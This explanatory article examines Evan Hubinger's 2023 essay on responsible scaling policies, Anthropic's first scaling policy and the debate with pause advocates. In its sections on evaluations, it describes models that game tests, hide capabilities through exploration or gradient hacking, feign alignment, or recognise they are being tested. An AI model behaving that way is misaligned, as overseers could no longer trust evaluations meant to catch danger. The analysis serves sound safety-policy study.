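# "RSPs are pauses done right": Evan Hubinger's 2023 case for conditional pauses in AI development

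## The 2023 calls for a pause and Anthropic's first scaling policy

"RSPs are pauses done right" is an essay that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2023. He was writing to people who, like him, thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and who wanted developers to stop building more capable models immediately. He urged them to campaign for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a developer states publicly which AI capabilities it can handle safely and when it must stop scaling until its protections improve. Scaling means building more capable models, mainly by training with more computing power and data. Hubinger summed up the idea as "evaluation-gated scaling". Anthropic had published the first RSP, which he helped to draft, a few weeks earlier, on 19 September.

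### The calls for a pause

The best-known call for a halt was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not make restarting depend on finishing those protocols.

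PauseAI wanted something longer and stricter. According to Khatsenkova (2023), in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, the software engineer Joep Meindertsma launched the group in May 2023 after stepping back from running a technology company, and it had nearly 300 members by mid-June. Meindertsma told her that asking companies nicely would not work because competition pushes them to keep going. He did not expect any developer to pause while its competitors continued, and he wanted a government to convene a summit to agree on a moratorium.

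Meindertsma set out the terms in a 2023 article with Otto Barten, who directs a nonprofit called the Existential Risk Observatory. They proposed that governments ban training any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Regulators would judge this from the amount of computation used in training, adjusted over time for more efficient algorithms. The United States and the United Kingdom could act first, and a treaty would follow. Development could continue only once regulators were convinced that a model would not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems keep improving AI systems. Before anyone built a system that posed those risks, researchers would also have to have "decisively solved" the technical problem of making such systems pursue the goals people intend. This is a very demanding resumption condition, meaning something that must be true before a paused developer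 may continue.

By autumn the group was holding street protests. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced demonstrations in six countries for 21 October 2023. For the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November, PauseAI (2023) called for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development. It wanted rules to apply before training starts, arguing that a capability is very hard to contain once it exists. Under an RSP, by contrast, the developer starts training, tests the model along the way, and stops if the results are bad enough.

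### Conditional and unconditional pauses

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing AI development on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was. Scott Alexander reported in his summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), that nobody defended a simple six-month halt. One objection was that companies might need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Hardware would also keep improving during the halt, so progress would jump when it resumed. The most careful companies would be the most likely to comply, while others caught up.

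One alternative was a conditional pause, a halt that begins only when a stated condition is met, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous capability. "Aim for conditional pauses", posted on 25 September, argued for this approach. The index page of the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the author only as AnonResearcherMajorAILab, a pseudonym that suggests a researcher at a major AI lab.

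The anonymous researcher thought a later pause would be better. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study, and clearer evidence of danger would make people willing to pause for longer. More people would also support a conditional pause, since it wouldn't require anyone to give up anything they are already doing. The researcher granted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game. Waiting also risks stopping too late, so the researcher proposed setting the trigger well below the point of danger.

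A critic in the comments replied that no one could write down a clear criterion for "too dangerous", so a ban on very large models had to be used instead until a regulator existed. The researcher answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was already such a criterion. Both needed a threshold, but they disagreed over whether to base it on a model's size or on what it can do in tests. Alexander thought the conditional plan's weakness was that developers might not know when they were close to dangerous AI.

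The researcher had regulation in mind, binding on every developer. An RSP is voluntary, and each company writes its own.

### ARC Evals and the escape clause

The idea of an RSP came from ARC Evals, which was then the model-testing team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and is now an independent organisation called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, says that an RSP specifies the level of AI capabilities that a developer is "prepared to handle safely with their current protective measures" and the conditions under which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those measures improve. A good RSP would also name the tests that give early warning, commit the developer to a response, and let outsiders check that it had kept its commitments.

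In one of the team's examples, a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would then need safeguards that stop users from getting that help, and security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). It could not deploy the model, even internally, without the safeguards. If its security fell short, it would have to protect the weights as best it could and build no more models with that ability until the security was good enough.

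ARC Evals hoped that RSPs would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because an RSP restricts development only if the danger appears. It did not think voluntary commitments would be enough. On 26 October it edited the page to make this clearer, after some readers worried that it was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were possible.

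It also acknowledged that the scheme could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while reckless ones sped ahead. It therefore proposed an escape clause that would let a developer set its commitments aside and continue scaling if it believed that the risk from other actors' scaling was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to keep working with governments to limit everyone's scaling, including its own, and tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". The developer would still be the one to decide whether the conditions for invoking the clause were met.

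### How Anthropic's version 1.0 worked

Anthropic (2023) wrote its policy with advice from ARC Evals and confined it to catastrophic risks, which it defined as an AI model directly causing harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. In the policy's central promise, on the second page, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for their level.

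The levels, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), are numbered tiers that require stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each tier has containment measures for training and storing a model, and deployment measures for using it.

| Level | What the model can do | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
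|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe (a chess program, a 2018 language model) | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2 and similar models in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Published model cards, rules on acceptable use, training to refuse harmful requests |
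| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that states can beat only at significant expense; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Intensive attempts by outside-calibre experts to draw out catastrophic help, all of which must fail; automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

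The tests are capabilities evaluations, which measure whether a model could do a task if it tried. Refusing harmful requests does not count in a model's favour, because someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing. Anthropic classed a model as ASL-3 even if it needed further work, costing up to 1% of its training budget, to reach that level.

Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, so a more efficient algorithm counts as extra compute. Because a model might cross a threshold between two tests, Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

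For autonomy, the policy sets a concrete warning threshold and lists five placeholder tasks, each of which should take a human expert two to eight hours. One is to write a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, and another is to plant a backdoor in an open-source language model. The model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and it reaches the threshold if it passes at least half of the tasks.

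Suppose Anthropic is training a new model whose effective compute was 1 unit at its last clean test. Anthropic tests it again at 4 units. The model passes two tasks out of five, or 40%, and training continues. At 16 units it passes three, or 60%, one of them only on the tenth try, and this sets off the alarm. The alarm level is therefore somewhere between 4 and 16 units. In the worst case it is just above 4, and the true ASL-3 threshold, which is six times the alarm level, would be just above 24. The model's effective compute could then still grow by half, from 16 to 24 units, without reaching the threshold while the testers finish.

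An alarm does not by itself stop anything. If the ASL-3 containment measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and carries on training. If they are not ready, it must pause and work out how dangerous the model is, and the result decides what happens next:

- If the tests turn out to have been too cautious and the model is not close to ASL-3, Anthropic writes new tests, updates the policy and resumes.
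- If the model is close to ASL-3, training stays stopped until the containment measures are in place. Anthropic must also have defined ASL-4 and written the tests for it.
- If the model has already passed the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and senior staff including the chief executive decide whether to delete them.

The policy set separate conditions for release. The model in our example could finish training under ASL-3 security and still go unused because experts had gotten dangerous help from it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. When it announced the policy, Anthropic argued that the arrangement would give it a direct incentive to solve safety problems, since solving them would "unlock further scaling".

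The tests were less precise than the arithmetic. Anthropic had no comparable pass mark for misuse. It was still developing its biological tests with outside specialists, and said that experts disagreed about which threats mattered. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict that margin with its techniques. Anthropic's own staff also decided whether an alarm was false, and a pause would depend on that judgement.

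The policy's biggest gap was ASL-4, which Anthropic thought it was too early to define. It promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It tentatively guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in some field, or might copy itself and survive in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. The safeguards might include outside audits and an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine safety measures, though no one then knew how to make such a case. So for the most dangerous systems, Anthropic had promised to pause without yet saying what would trigger the pause or end it, and it would set both conditions itself.

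### Competitors, emergencies and revision

Version 1.0 has no general exception for competition. Anthropic assessed a model's risk against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks but excluded other companies' language models. It explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model would not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

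The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency. If a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence, Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would do this only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The exception is much narrower than what ARC Evals had suggested, since an ordinary commercial rival would hardly qualify, but Anthropic did not commit to declaring that its own scaling had become unsafe.

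Revising the policy was the easier way for Anthropic to avoid a pause. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had a role in choosing the company's directors, but it did not need the trust's consent. Anthropic would record each change in the document before putting it into effect, and it expected most changes to be small, such as a new level or an adjusted test. The board could change any part of the policy through this process, including the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

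## Hubinger's argument, step by step

Hubinger posted *RSPs are pauses done right* on 14 October 2023. He began by disclosing a conflict of interest: he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. Before joining the company, he spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. He told commenters that he was writing about RSPs in general and not on Anthropic's behalf, and in those comments he mostly declined to discuss Anthropic's own RSP. In a comment elsewhere, he wrote that Anthropic's conditions for pausing were very clear, but that those conditions and the resulting safeguards were "insufficient to prevent AI existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

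### From a pause to a resumption condition

Anyone who asks for a pause rather than a permanent stop expects it to end, and so presumably has a condition for resuming in mind. Hubinger's central argument was that these people should campaign for RSPs to include that condition. He thought companies and governments didn't know how to respond to calls for a "pause" because, unlike "enact an RSP", the word names no particular policy.

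Some people wanted an indefinite pause. Hubinger sympathised but thought this was not yet realistic, because companies and governments would have to give up too much that they already had. He thought RSPs were still the best route even to a full stop, using thresholds that are "essentially impossible to meet". On this view, a ban is the same kind of policy as a brief pause, but with a condition for restarting that is harder to meet.

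Commenters under *RSPs are pauses done right* found two weak points in this inference. One commenter proposed resuming development once scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build human-level AI without a large risk of extinction. No one could yet turn that condition into a benchmark, the commenter wrote, so a call for a pause had to stay vague. The second weak point is that the inference covers how a pause ends but not when it begins. Another commenter accepted that a well-worked-out end condition might look much like an RSP, but still wanted a moratorium until countries had agreed on acceptable RSPs. Under Hubinger's plan, by contrast, companies keep scaling until a test result triggers a pause.

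Hubinger was content with that. He would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial existential risk. If it did, he thought "we've mostly already lost", because no government had suitable regulation ready. The commenter shared the intuition but, with 1% of the world's population being 80 million people, didn't trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power.

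The title also caused arguments, since "done right" suggests that everyone else is doing it wrong. Hubinger explained that he favoured pausing and that RSPs were the most effective way he knew to do it, but he did not think they were the only policy worth pursuing.

### Which tests Hubinger trusted

A policy that ties scaling to test results depends on the quality of those tests. Hubinger distinguished capabilities evaluations, which Anthropic's policy relied on, from safety evaluations. Capabilities evaluations test what a model could do, such as copy itself to other computers. Safety evaluations test when it would actually try to do something harmful, such as talk people out of shutting it down. He believed that developers could already evaluate capabilities reliably, with careful engineering, but that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations.

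He had given his reasons that July in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), where he called the second kind "alignment evaluations". He sorted tests into four types by how the tester runs them, and asked what must be true for each type to give reliable results. Three of the types examine a model's behaviour, and two of those involve fine-tuning, which is extra training on the task.

| Type of test | What the tester does | What must be true | What it can measure |
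|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, no fine-tuning | Gives the model questions or tasks as it stands | The model is not gaming the test | Capabilities or safety, but unreliably in advanced models |
| Behaviour, after reinforcement learning | Rewards the model for succeeding at the task, then measures its success | The model is not "exploration hacking", or avoiding success so that there is never anything to reward | Mainly capabilities |
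| Behaviour, after training on examples | Trains the model on sample answers, then tests it on fresh questions of the same kind | The model is not "gradient hacking", or influencing how training changes it | Capabilities |
| Understanding-based | Checks whether the developer understands its model | Unknown | Safety |

A model that recognizes it is being tested can give whatever answers suit it, and without fine-tuning, nothing corrects those answers. More realistic tests would not solve this, because a cautious model could treat every situation as a test until it saw something a tester could not fake, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

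Fine-tuning makes it much harder for a model to hide what it can do. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help develop biological weapons. They write multiple-choice questions, train the model on half of them and test it on the rest. The training penalizes wrong answers, so a model that is pretending to be ignorant will tend to start answering correctly. To keep pretending, it would have to predict in detail how training would change it. Hubinger thought this so difficult that testers could probably trust such results until models were well past human ability, unless a developer had given the model access to its own weights or a place to record commitments to itself.

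The same method does little to show whether a model is safe. If testers train a model to copy itself, they learn whether it can, but not whether it would have tried without that training. Hubinger was especially worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves some other goal of its own. Such a model already gives the answers testers want, so training has nothing to correct.

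Evidence from later models gives Hubinger some support on this point. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker described models that recognised test scenarios and sometimes named the safety group they associated with them. The speaker also reported more signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Understanding-based evaluations

Hubinger's proposed answer was the understanding-based evaluation, which a developer passes by showing that it understands its model well enough to rule out hidden dangers. He had introduced the idea in March 2023 in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. Catching a deceptive model by watching its behaviour means outwitting a capable system, and he thought this might be harder than training an honest model in the first place. He also feared that governments would adopt behavioural tests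 as the official standard, leaving companies little reason to do more than pass them.

He wanted a test that did not favour any one research method, that demanded enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and that became stricter as models became more capable. None of the existing techniques was good enough:

- Causal scrubbing checks a proposed explanation of how a model works by altering the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. A developer could pass by declaring every part relevant.
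- Auditing games, in which researchers look for differences between models, measure how good the researchers' tools are. They do not show how well anyone understands one particular model.
- Asking developers to predict what a model will do in new situations sounds promising, but they could train a similar model and copy down what it did.

He called the problem extremely critical and open. Seven months later, his plan for RSPs depended on someone solving it.

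### The five steps

The plan in *RSPs are pauses done right* runs as follows:

1. Companies publish RSPs. They commit to stop scaling when models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet certain targets for safety or security. At first, capabilities evaluations do almost all the work, by showing that a model could not seize control from humans even if it tried. For models that might be able to, every RSP states openly that nobody yet knows what would show them to be safe.
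2. Governments see the system in place and "use it as a basis to enact hard regulation".
3. Researchers solve the problem of understanding-based evaluations by the time the rules have to specify what a potentially dangerous model must pass.
4. Governments make those evaluations a legal requirement for scaling past any model that might be capable of a takeover.
5. Companies that reach such models either pass, because they have learned enough about how the models work internally, or may not scale any further until they can. The block would push them to move resources from scaling into that research.

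Hubinger presented this as one possible way for things to go well. He did not expect it to happen by default, and he was "very worried" that any of the steps could fail.

The second step makes a voluntary commitment mandatory. Without it, the block in step five applies only to companies that choose to obey it, and each company decides for itself whether it has passed. Readers could easily miss this, because the only existing RSP was voluntary. In an early 2025 review of *RSPs are pauses done right*, one commenter wrote that "voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, but that the same claim about RSPs enforced by regulation could be roughly right. Hubinger replied that he had stressed regulation about as strongly as he could. The commenter agreed that the text did so but still thought the title gave the wrong impression.

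He asked campaigners to press every leading company for an RSP, and then to press governments to make RSPs mandatory and, if possible, stricter. He thought a good RSP would use fine-tuning in its capabilities evaluations and give outsiders some evidence that the tests were honest, for example by committing to an external auditor. It would also leave an "explicitly empty hole" where the safety evaluation for the most dangerous models would eventually go. Once researchers had worked out how to do that evaluation, campaigners would have to get governments to require it. He was especially worried about this step, though he thought the public would readily accept that companies should understand what they build.

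### Six reasons for liking RSPs

Most of Hubinger's reasons concern what companies and governments could be persuaded to do. His first reason was that an RSP is specific enough to adopt and that Anthropic had already adopted one.

The second was that RSPs offer early wins. Hubinger quoted his 2022 essay, *AI coordination needs clear wins*, which drew on research finding that US presidents tend to gain influence by getting laws through Congress, rather than use it up. On his view, safety advocates should likewise start with small victories, even RSPs with obvious gaps, and build on them. The 2022 essay also warns that trying and failing has the opposite effect. Hubinger left that sentence out of the 2023 post, but it matters for RSPs because a company that published one and then backed out would hand the policy's supporters a public defeat.

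Hubinger's third reason was that voluntary commitments are one of the best ways to get regulation. When "80% of the players have committed to safety standards" and the rest are pressing ahead without them, he argued, the obvious step for a government is to make everyone follow the standards. He gave no historical examples. He was open to approaching governments first, but had seen far more progress from starting with companies. Joe Collman, a persistent critic in the comments, replied that giving governments an obvious thing to do did not make it a solution. He feared RSPs that looked adequate to a government but weren't, and considered them much worse than clearly inadequate ones. Hubinger shared the worry and said it was part of why he wanted more public scrutiny of RSPs.

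Fourth, RSPs restrict a company only when its models have capabilities linked to some specific harm, which makes them easier to take seriously than a general halt. Hubinger did not think it mattered much which capabilities the tests measured, because he expected dangerous capabilities to rise together. Testers could therefore concentrate on those that worried policymakers most.

The fifth reason was that the strictest conditions apply to models that don't exist yet, and people are more willing to give up possible future profits than profits they are already making. An RSP also need not provoke people who think current methods will never produce human-level AI, because if they are right, those conditions will never apply. Advocates of openly released models could accept one too, since they could still release models below a threshold, though a lower one than for models that companies keep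 to themselves. But by the time a company reaches a threshold, it will be giving up present profits, which Hubinger thought nobody would sacrifice in 2023.

Only the sixth reason is directly about safety. Hubinger believed that developers need to understand a model to know that it is safe, and that most people would find this requirement reasonable.

### Krueger's objection to the capabilities tests

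Hubinger had written that developers could do capabilities evaluations "reliably and robustly". The machine learning researcher David Krueger strongly disagreed in a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* on 22 November. He wrote that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, and that nobody can predict when the next will arrive. One example was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. A model connected to software tools might also do far more than it could alone. Developers can fine-tune their models and look inside them, but Krueger doubted this would be enough in competition with "the entire world's ingenuity". He thought it would take years of research to find out how far Hubinger's claim was true.

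Hubinger answered the next day that "probably my original statement there was too strong". He still thought the problem was manageable, for three reasons:

- Techniques such as chain of thought added little on most tasks, compared with what scaling added.
- Testers could look for the abilities that would make such techniques work better, such as a model's ability to correct its own mistakes.
- The problem arises mainly when a company releases a model widely. It could keep its largest model for internal research, or share it with a few partners whose tools it could test.

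The first reason has become less convincing. Within a year OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the approach has since become standard. The third reason, which Hubinger considered the most important, is sound but limited. He suggested that an RSP could restrict deployment once a model became good enough at correcting itself. But this would mean withholding a company's best model from most of its customers, a much heavier commitment than running better tests.

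Other organisations later sided with Krueger on the main point. METR (2024), which had devised RSPs, acknowledged that it is "hard to upper-bound what might be possible with clever prompting and tooling". In January 2025, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* disputed Hubinger's confidence in training on examples. Redwood, a nonprofit AI safety group, was less worried about gradient hacking than about "more boring failures". For example, a model might do a task best in a way no human would, so training it to imitate human examples would understate its ability. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, concluded that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

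### Suppressed capabilities and untested dangers

Hubinger's claim that dangerous capabilities rise together has some support. *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues, found that scores on popular benchmarks correlate highly with model scale, which suggests that most of them measure much the same general ability. But a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that once RSPs require a company to pass particular tests, it will try to suppress the capabilities they measure, and those will stop rising with the others. Hubinger does not appear to have replied.

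Fine-tuning partly answers this objection, because it can undo shallow suppression such as training a model to refuse. It would help less if a company had removed biology texts from the training data. That model might be unable to help with a biological weapon, and testers could infer nothing about its hacking skill from its low score. The post proposes checking whether capabilities are correlated and changing course if they are not. That would require testers to keep measuring capabilities that the policy doesn't depend on.

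Hubinger himself pointed out that correlation has another drawback, because dangerous capabilities "could all come at you at once". He suggested testing models during training and strictly limiting how far a company could scale beyond the last model it had shown to be safe. He thought this would work as long as progress was even slightly gradual.

Collman was more concerned about dangers that nobody had thought to test for. In his view, an RSP takes effect only when testers detect a capability and realise that it is dangerous, and they can fail at either. Tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. He wanted companies to pause until they could provide strong evidence that no catastrophic problems were left to discover.

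Hubinger agreed about the danger and said it was why he put his hopes in understanding-based evaluations. Developers who understood a model would notice problems that other tests had missed. But he opposed writing such a test into RSPs straight away, because any version people could define in 2023 would be too easy to game. Collman replied that an RSP could require the test without defining it, by stating what the test had to establish and letting outsiders judge whether a proposed version was good enough. For example, the RSP could require approval from two out of three named researchers known for their caution.

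Hubinger wanted governments to make the evaluations mandatory "once we have" them, but he did not spell out what should happen if dangerous models came first. A company could read a gap in its policy as a reason to stop or as the absence of any requirement. Collman's version was better than leaving a gap because it would require the company to stop.

### The unsolved problem in step three

The commenter "aysja" thought that asking for concrete policies could do harm. Under pressure to produce numbers, researchers would measure what was easy to measure and overestimate how much they understood. The commenter had seen this in neuroscience, where researchers study attention by changing the number of green blocks on a screen and recording reaction times. They run many such experiments, yet admit privately that they have no idea what attention is. The commenter also thought that a plan called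 "responsible" should say plainly that its authors could not yet promise to keep anyone alive.

Hubinger replied that he had been explicit about which tests didn't exist. He wrote that he did not assume anyone would solve the problem. But he argued that every account of how AI could go well had to include a solution to something unsolved, so it was "extremely unfair" to criticise his for that alone. He said that anyone with an account that did not depend on safety evaluations should share it.

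One commenter, who worked at Redwood, suggested that developers could aim to show that an AI system, given enough monitoring and restrictions, would fail to cause a disaster even if it tried. Developers could then use such systems to speed up safety research. This approach, known as AI control, relies on capabilities evaluations. The commenter thought it might reach "barely acceptable" safety for systems of roughly human ability, with a 1–5% chance of catastrophe each year, but probably would not work for systems far beyond that.

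Hubinger's defence answers the charge that he hid an assumption, since the third step states it openly. It offers weaker support for his claim that RSPs are the best form of pause. If a government halted scaling first, researchers would still need to solve the problem eventually, but they would not need to finish before the dangerous models arrived.

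## Replies from people who wanted a pause

The first replies to Hubinger's essay came within a day, and the argument continued past the British summit at Bletchley Park in early November. Those who replied included Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, and Akash Wasil, who worked with Control AI, a campaign group launched that October. Greg Colbourn, Adam Scholl and Joe Collman commented as individuals. None of the five wrote on behalf of PauseAI.

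### Whether a pause is already a clear demand

Hubinger had claimed that companies don't know how to respond to calls for a pause. In a 15 October comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, Colbourn answered, "Stop building bigger AIs!" He thought people could work out later whether, when and how to restart. He found Hubinger's claim enraging, and compared it to fossil fuel companies saying they didn't know what they could do about climate change. He believed that developers had already passed the point where they should stop. He could accept Hubinger's idea of an RSP with impossible thresholds, but only if RSPs were going to remain in use anyway.

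Another commenter made the same point more calmly in the LessWrong thread, writing that under a pause developers stop building cutting-edge models, while under an RSP they stop later if certain tests come out badly and restart if other tests come out well. The commenter thought the RSP was less nebulous, "but only a bit". Hubinger replied that nobody knew what condition should end a pause, and that nobody was willing to defend a six-month pause, which he agreed was actionable. Someone then offered to defend it, quoting the open letter's "at least 6 months". Hubinger asked how much longer than six months, and when the pause would end, if ever.

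Hubinger had a point about when a pause would end, which a government would need to settle before writing a law. But a company can obey a demand to stop without knowing when it may restart, so his point does not support the claim that companies can't tell what campaigners want.

Aguirre had organised the open letter, and in September he told Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British summit as a way of slowing AI down. His objection to Hubinger, in a reply on 14 October, was about the burden of proof. He wrote that a pause had to actually happen and that nobody should lift it until someone had shown that the risk was gone. He wanted a pause because developers were racing to run giant experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, regardless of what any particular model could do. By his account, the open letter had asked for this,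 with six months as the minimum.

Aguirre also disliked the assumption that a pause would be temporary. Developers might discover that they did not know how to make the next generation of models safe, or that doing so was impossible. A company that pauses alone until it believes its model is safe also still faces the same competitive pressure, first not to pause and then to restart as soon as it can. If regulators set the limits instead, he thought developers should have to show an outside body that scaling is safe before they continue.

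Hubinger also wanted regulation, so he and Aguirre disagreed mainly about the years before it arrived, when companies would be relying on their own RSPs. Hubinger did not reply to Aguirre or Colbourn on the EA Forum.

Nate Soares, of Hubinger's former employer the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wanted not scaling to be the default. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) quotes him as saying that things would look much less dire if developers promised not to scale unless they really needed to, and listed what would count as needing to. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that a good RSP would put the burden of proof on the company. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP did so only for the company's most dangerous models, in a part that Anthropic had not yet written.

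### Cover for scaling

On 17 October, Scholl added a quotation from a podcast interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that the policy "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Scholl took this to mean that Amodei liked RSPs partly because they constrained scaling so little. The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer is supposed to keep scaling under any conditional pause until a danger appears. It does show that Amodei was presenting the feature critics disliked as an advantage.

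Collman, who had found the interview, wrote that, judging by its language alone, he would take Anthropic's policy for "an excuse to continue scaling while being respectably cautious". He also objected to the name because he thought it implied that scaling would continue, as "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will. He suggested "responsible training and deployment policy" instead. His larger fear, set out in the comments on Hubinger's essay, was that safety advocates would get a policy they hoped implied a later pause, but that companies would read it differently when the time came and carry on. Regulators would support the companies, he feared, because they were doing "everything practical". Hubinger called this a serious concern.

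Collman made two proposals that would have exposed such a misreading early:

- An RSP should say openly that a pause might last for years. Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but to Collman this sounded like planning for six months, when the company might need ten years.
- Each company should publish two policies, one that it would follow alone and a stricter one that it would follow if its rivals did too. If the two were identical, he thought, the company had made a mistake.

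Hubinger, who noted that he was not a lawyer, thought antitrust law ruled out the second proposal unless the White House created an exemption. Another commenter thought companies should go ahead anyway and defend themselves in court. But a company can announce on its own which rules it would accept from a regulator, so the legal problem affects only part of Collman's idea.

A commenter in the Alignment Forum thread suggested telling real commitments from cosmetic ones by asking companies to commit to a condition they do not already expect to meet, such as getting a well-known pessimist's approval for a training run. If no company would agree to such a condition, the commenter wrote, then "RSPs are a means to avoid pausing".

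Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused RSP supporters of dishonesty. In an October 2023 essay, they argued that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should already have stopped, but were much louder in endorsing RSPs. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, and cowardice rather than strategy. They wrote that it made their own lobbying harder because it misled everyone else about what the field believed.

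In *AI #35* (2023), Mowshowitz did not go as far as Leahy and Alfour's accusation of lying, because he did not think that keeping quiet about a belief, or even misleading people, was the same as lying. But he agreed with them that it was a bad strategy for the labs and the main safety organisations to keep calling stronger measures "extreme". The accusation fits some RSP supporters poorly, since Hubinger said in his essay that he sympathised with people who wanted a full stop.

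### What policymakers would hear

Wasil called Hubinger's essay the clearest account of RSPs so far but was still disappointed by it. He thought the discussion had become a "motte-and-bailey", in which people make a bold claim and retreat to a safer one when challenged. In his view, supporters would praise RSPs in general with an ideal policy in mind, while the only existing policy was much weaker, and policymakers would come away with "a misleadingly positive impression".

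In the ideal he described, a company would name its tests and say what it would do if a model failed them. For example, if a model scored above 20 on one test for deception, the company would stop scaling until the model scored below 10 on a more conservative one. It would also have evidence that the tests worked and a way of dealing with competitors who ignored the scheme. In Anthropic's 22-page policy, three commitments stood out to him: to test at least once every fourfold increase in effective compute, to have good security before its models could help with biological weapons, and to define ASL-4 by that point.

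Wasil overstated Anthropic's escape clause when he wrote that the company could break its commitments if it feared losing the race to a less careful competitor. ARC Evals had suggested such a clause, but version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency.

One commenter defended Anthropic and ARC Evals by saying that nobody knew how to write the policy Wasil wanted. Wasil more or less agreed, but argued that if no one could write a good enough RSP, supporters should stop promoting RSPs to governments and tell them that the race was awful and that a pause might have to last for decades. Governments could meanwhile start work on monitoring hardware and on emergency powers. Wasil also thought that with a week or two and a few advisers he could write better commitments than Anthropic's, though Anthropic might find them too burdensome to adopt.

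Wasil had said he would be more sympathetic if RSP supporters called for a moratorium, a cap on computing power or a licensing regime, and presented RSPs as useful in the meantime. Hubinger replied, "I definitely agree with this," which narrowed the disagreement.

Wasil also believed that when respected organisations call a moratorium unrealistic, they make it less realistic. He first accused ARC Evals of calling supporters of a moratorium extreme. When a commenter asked where it had said so, he changed this to say that ARC Evals had implied they were unrealistic. Someone else then found the word "extreme" in Amodei's podcast interview. Amodei had expressed some sympathy with people who wanted to stop building AI, but said that their "extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

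Wasil also made his case outside the AI safety forums. In an article for OMFIF (2023), a think tank for central banks and public investors, he wrote that some AI companies thought they should be allowed to keep racing as long as they promised to run tests. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, called voluntary commitments "an inappropriate and insufficient response" to the risk of extinction. They proposed a global cap on the computing power used in training and a multinational consortium to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight.

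### Comparison with ordinary risk management

In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, the founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, compared RSPs with ISO/IEC 31000, a general risk management standard used in many industries. He concluded that RSPs were worse than the methods those industries already used, and that AI companies would do better to start from those methods.

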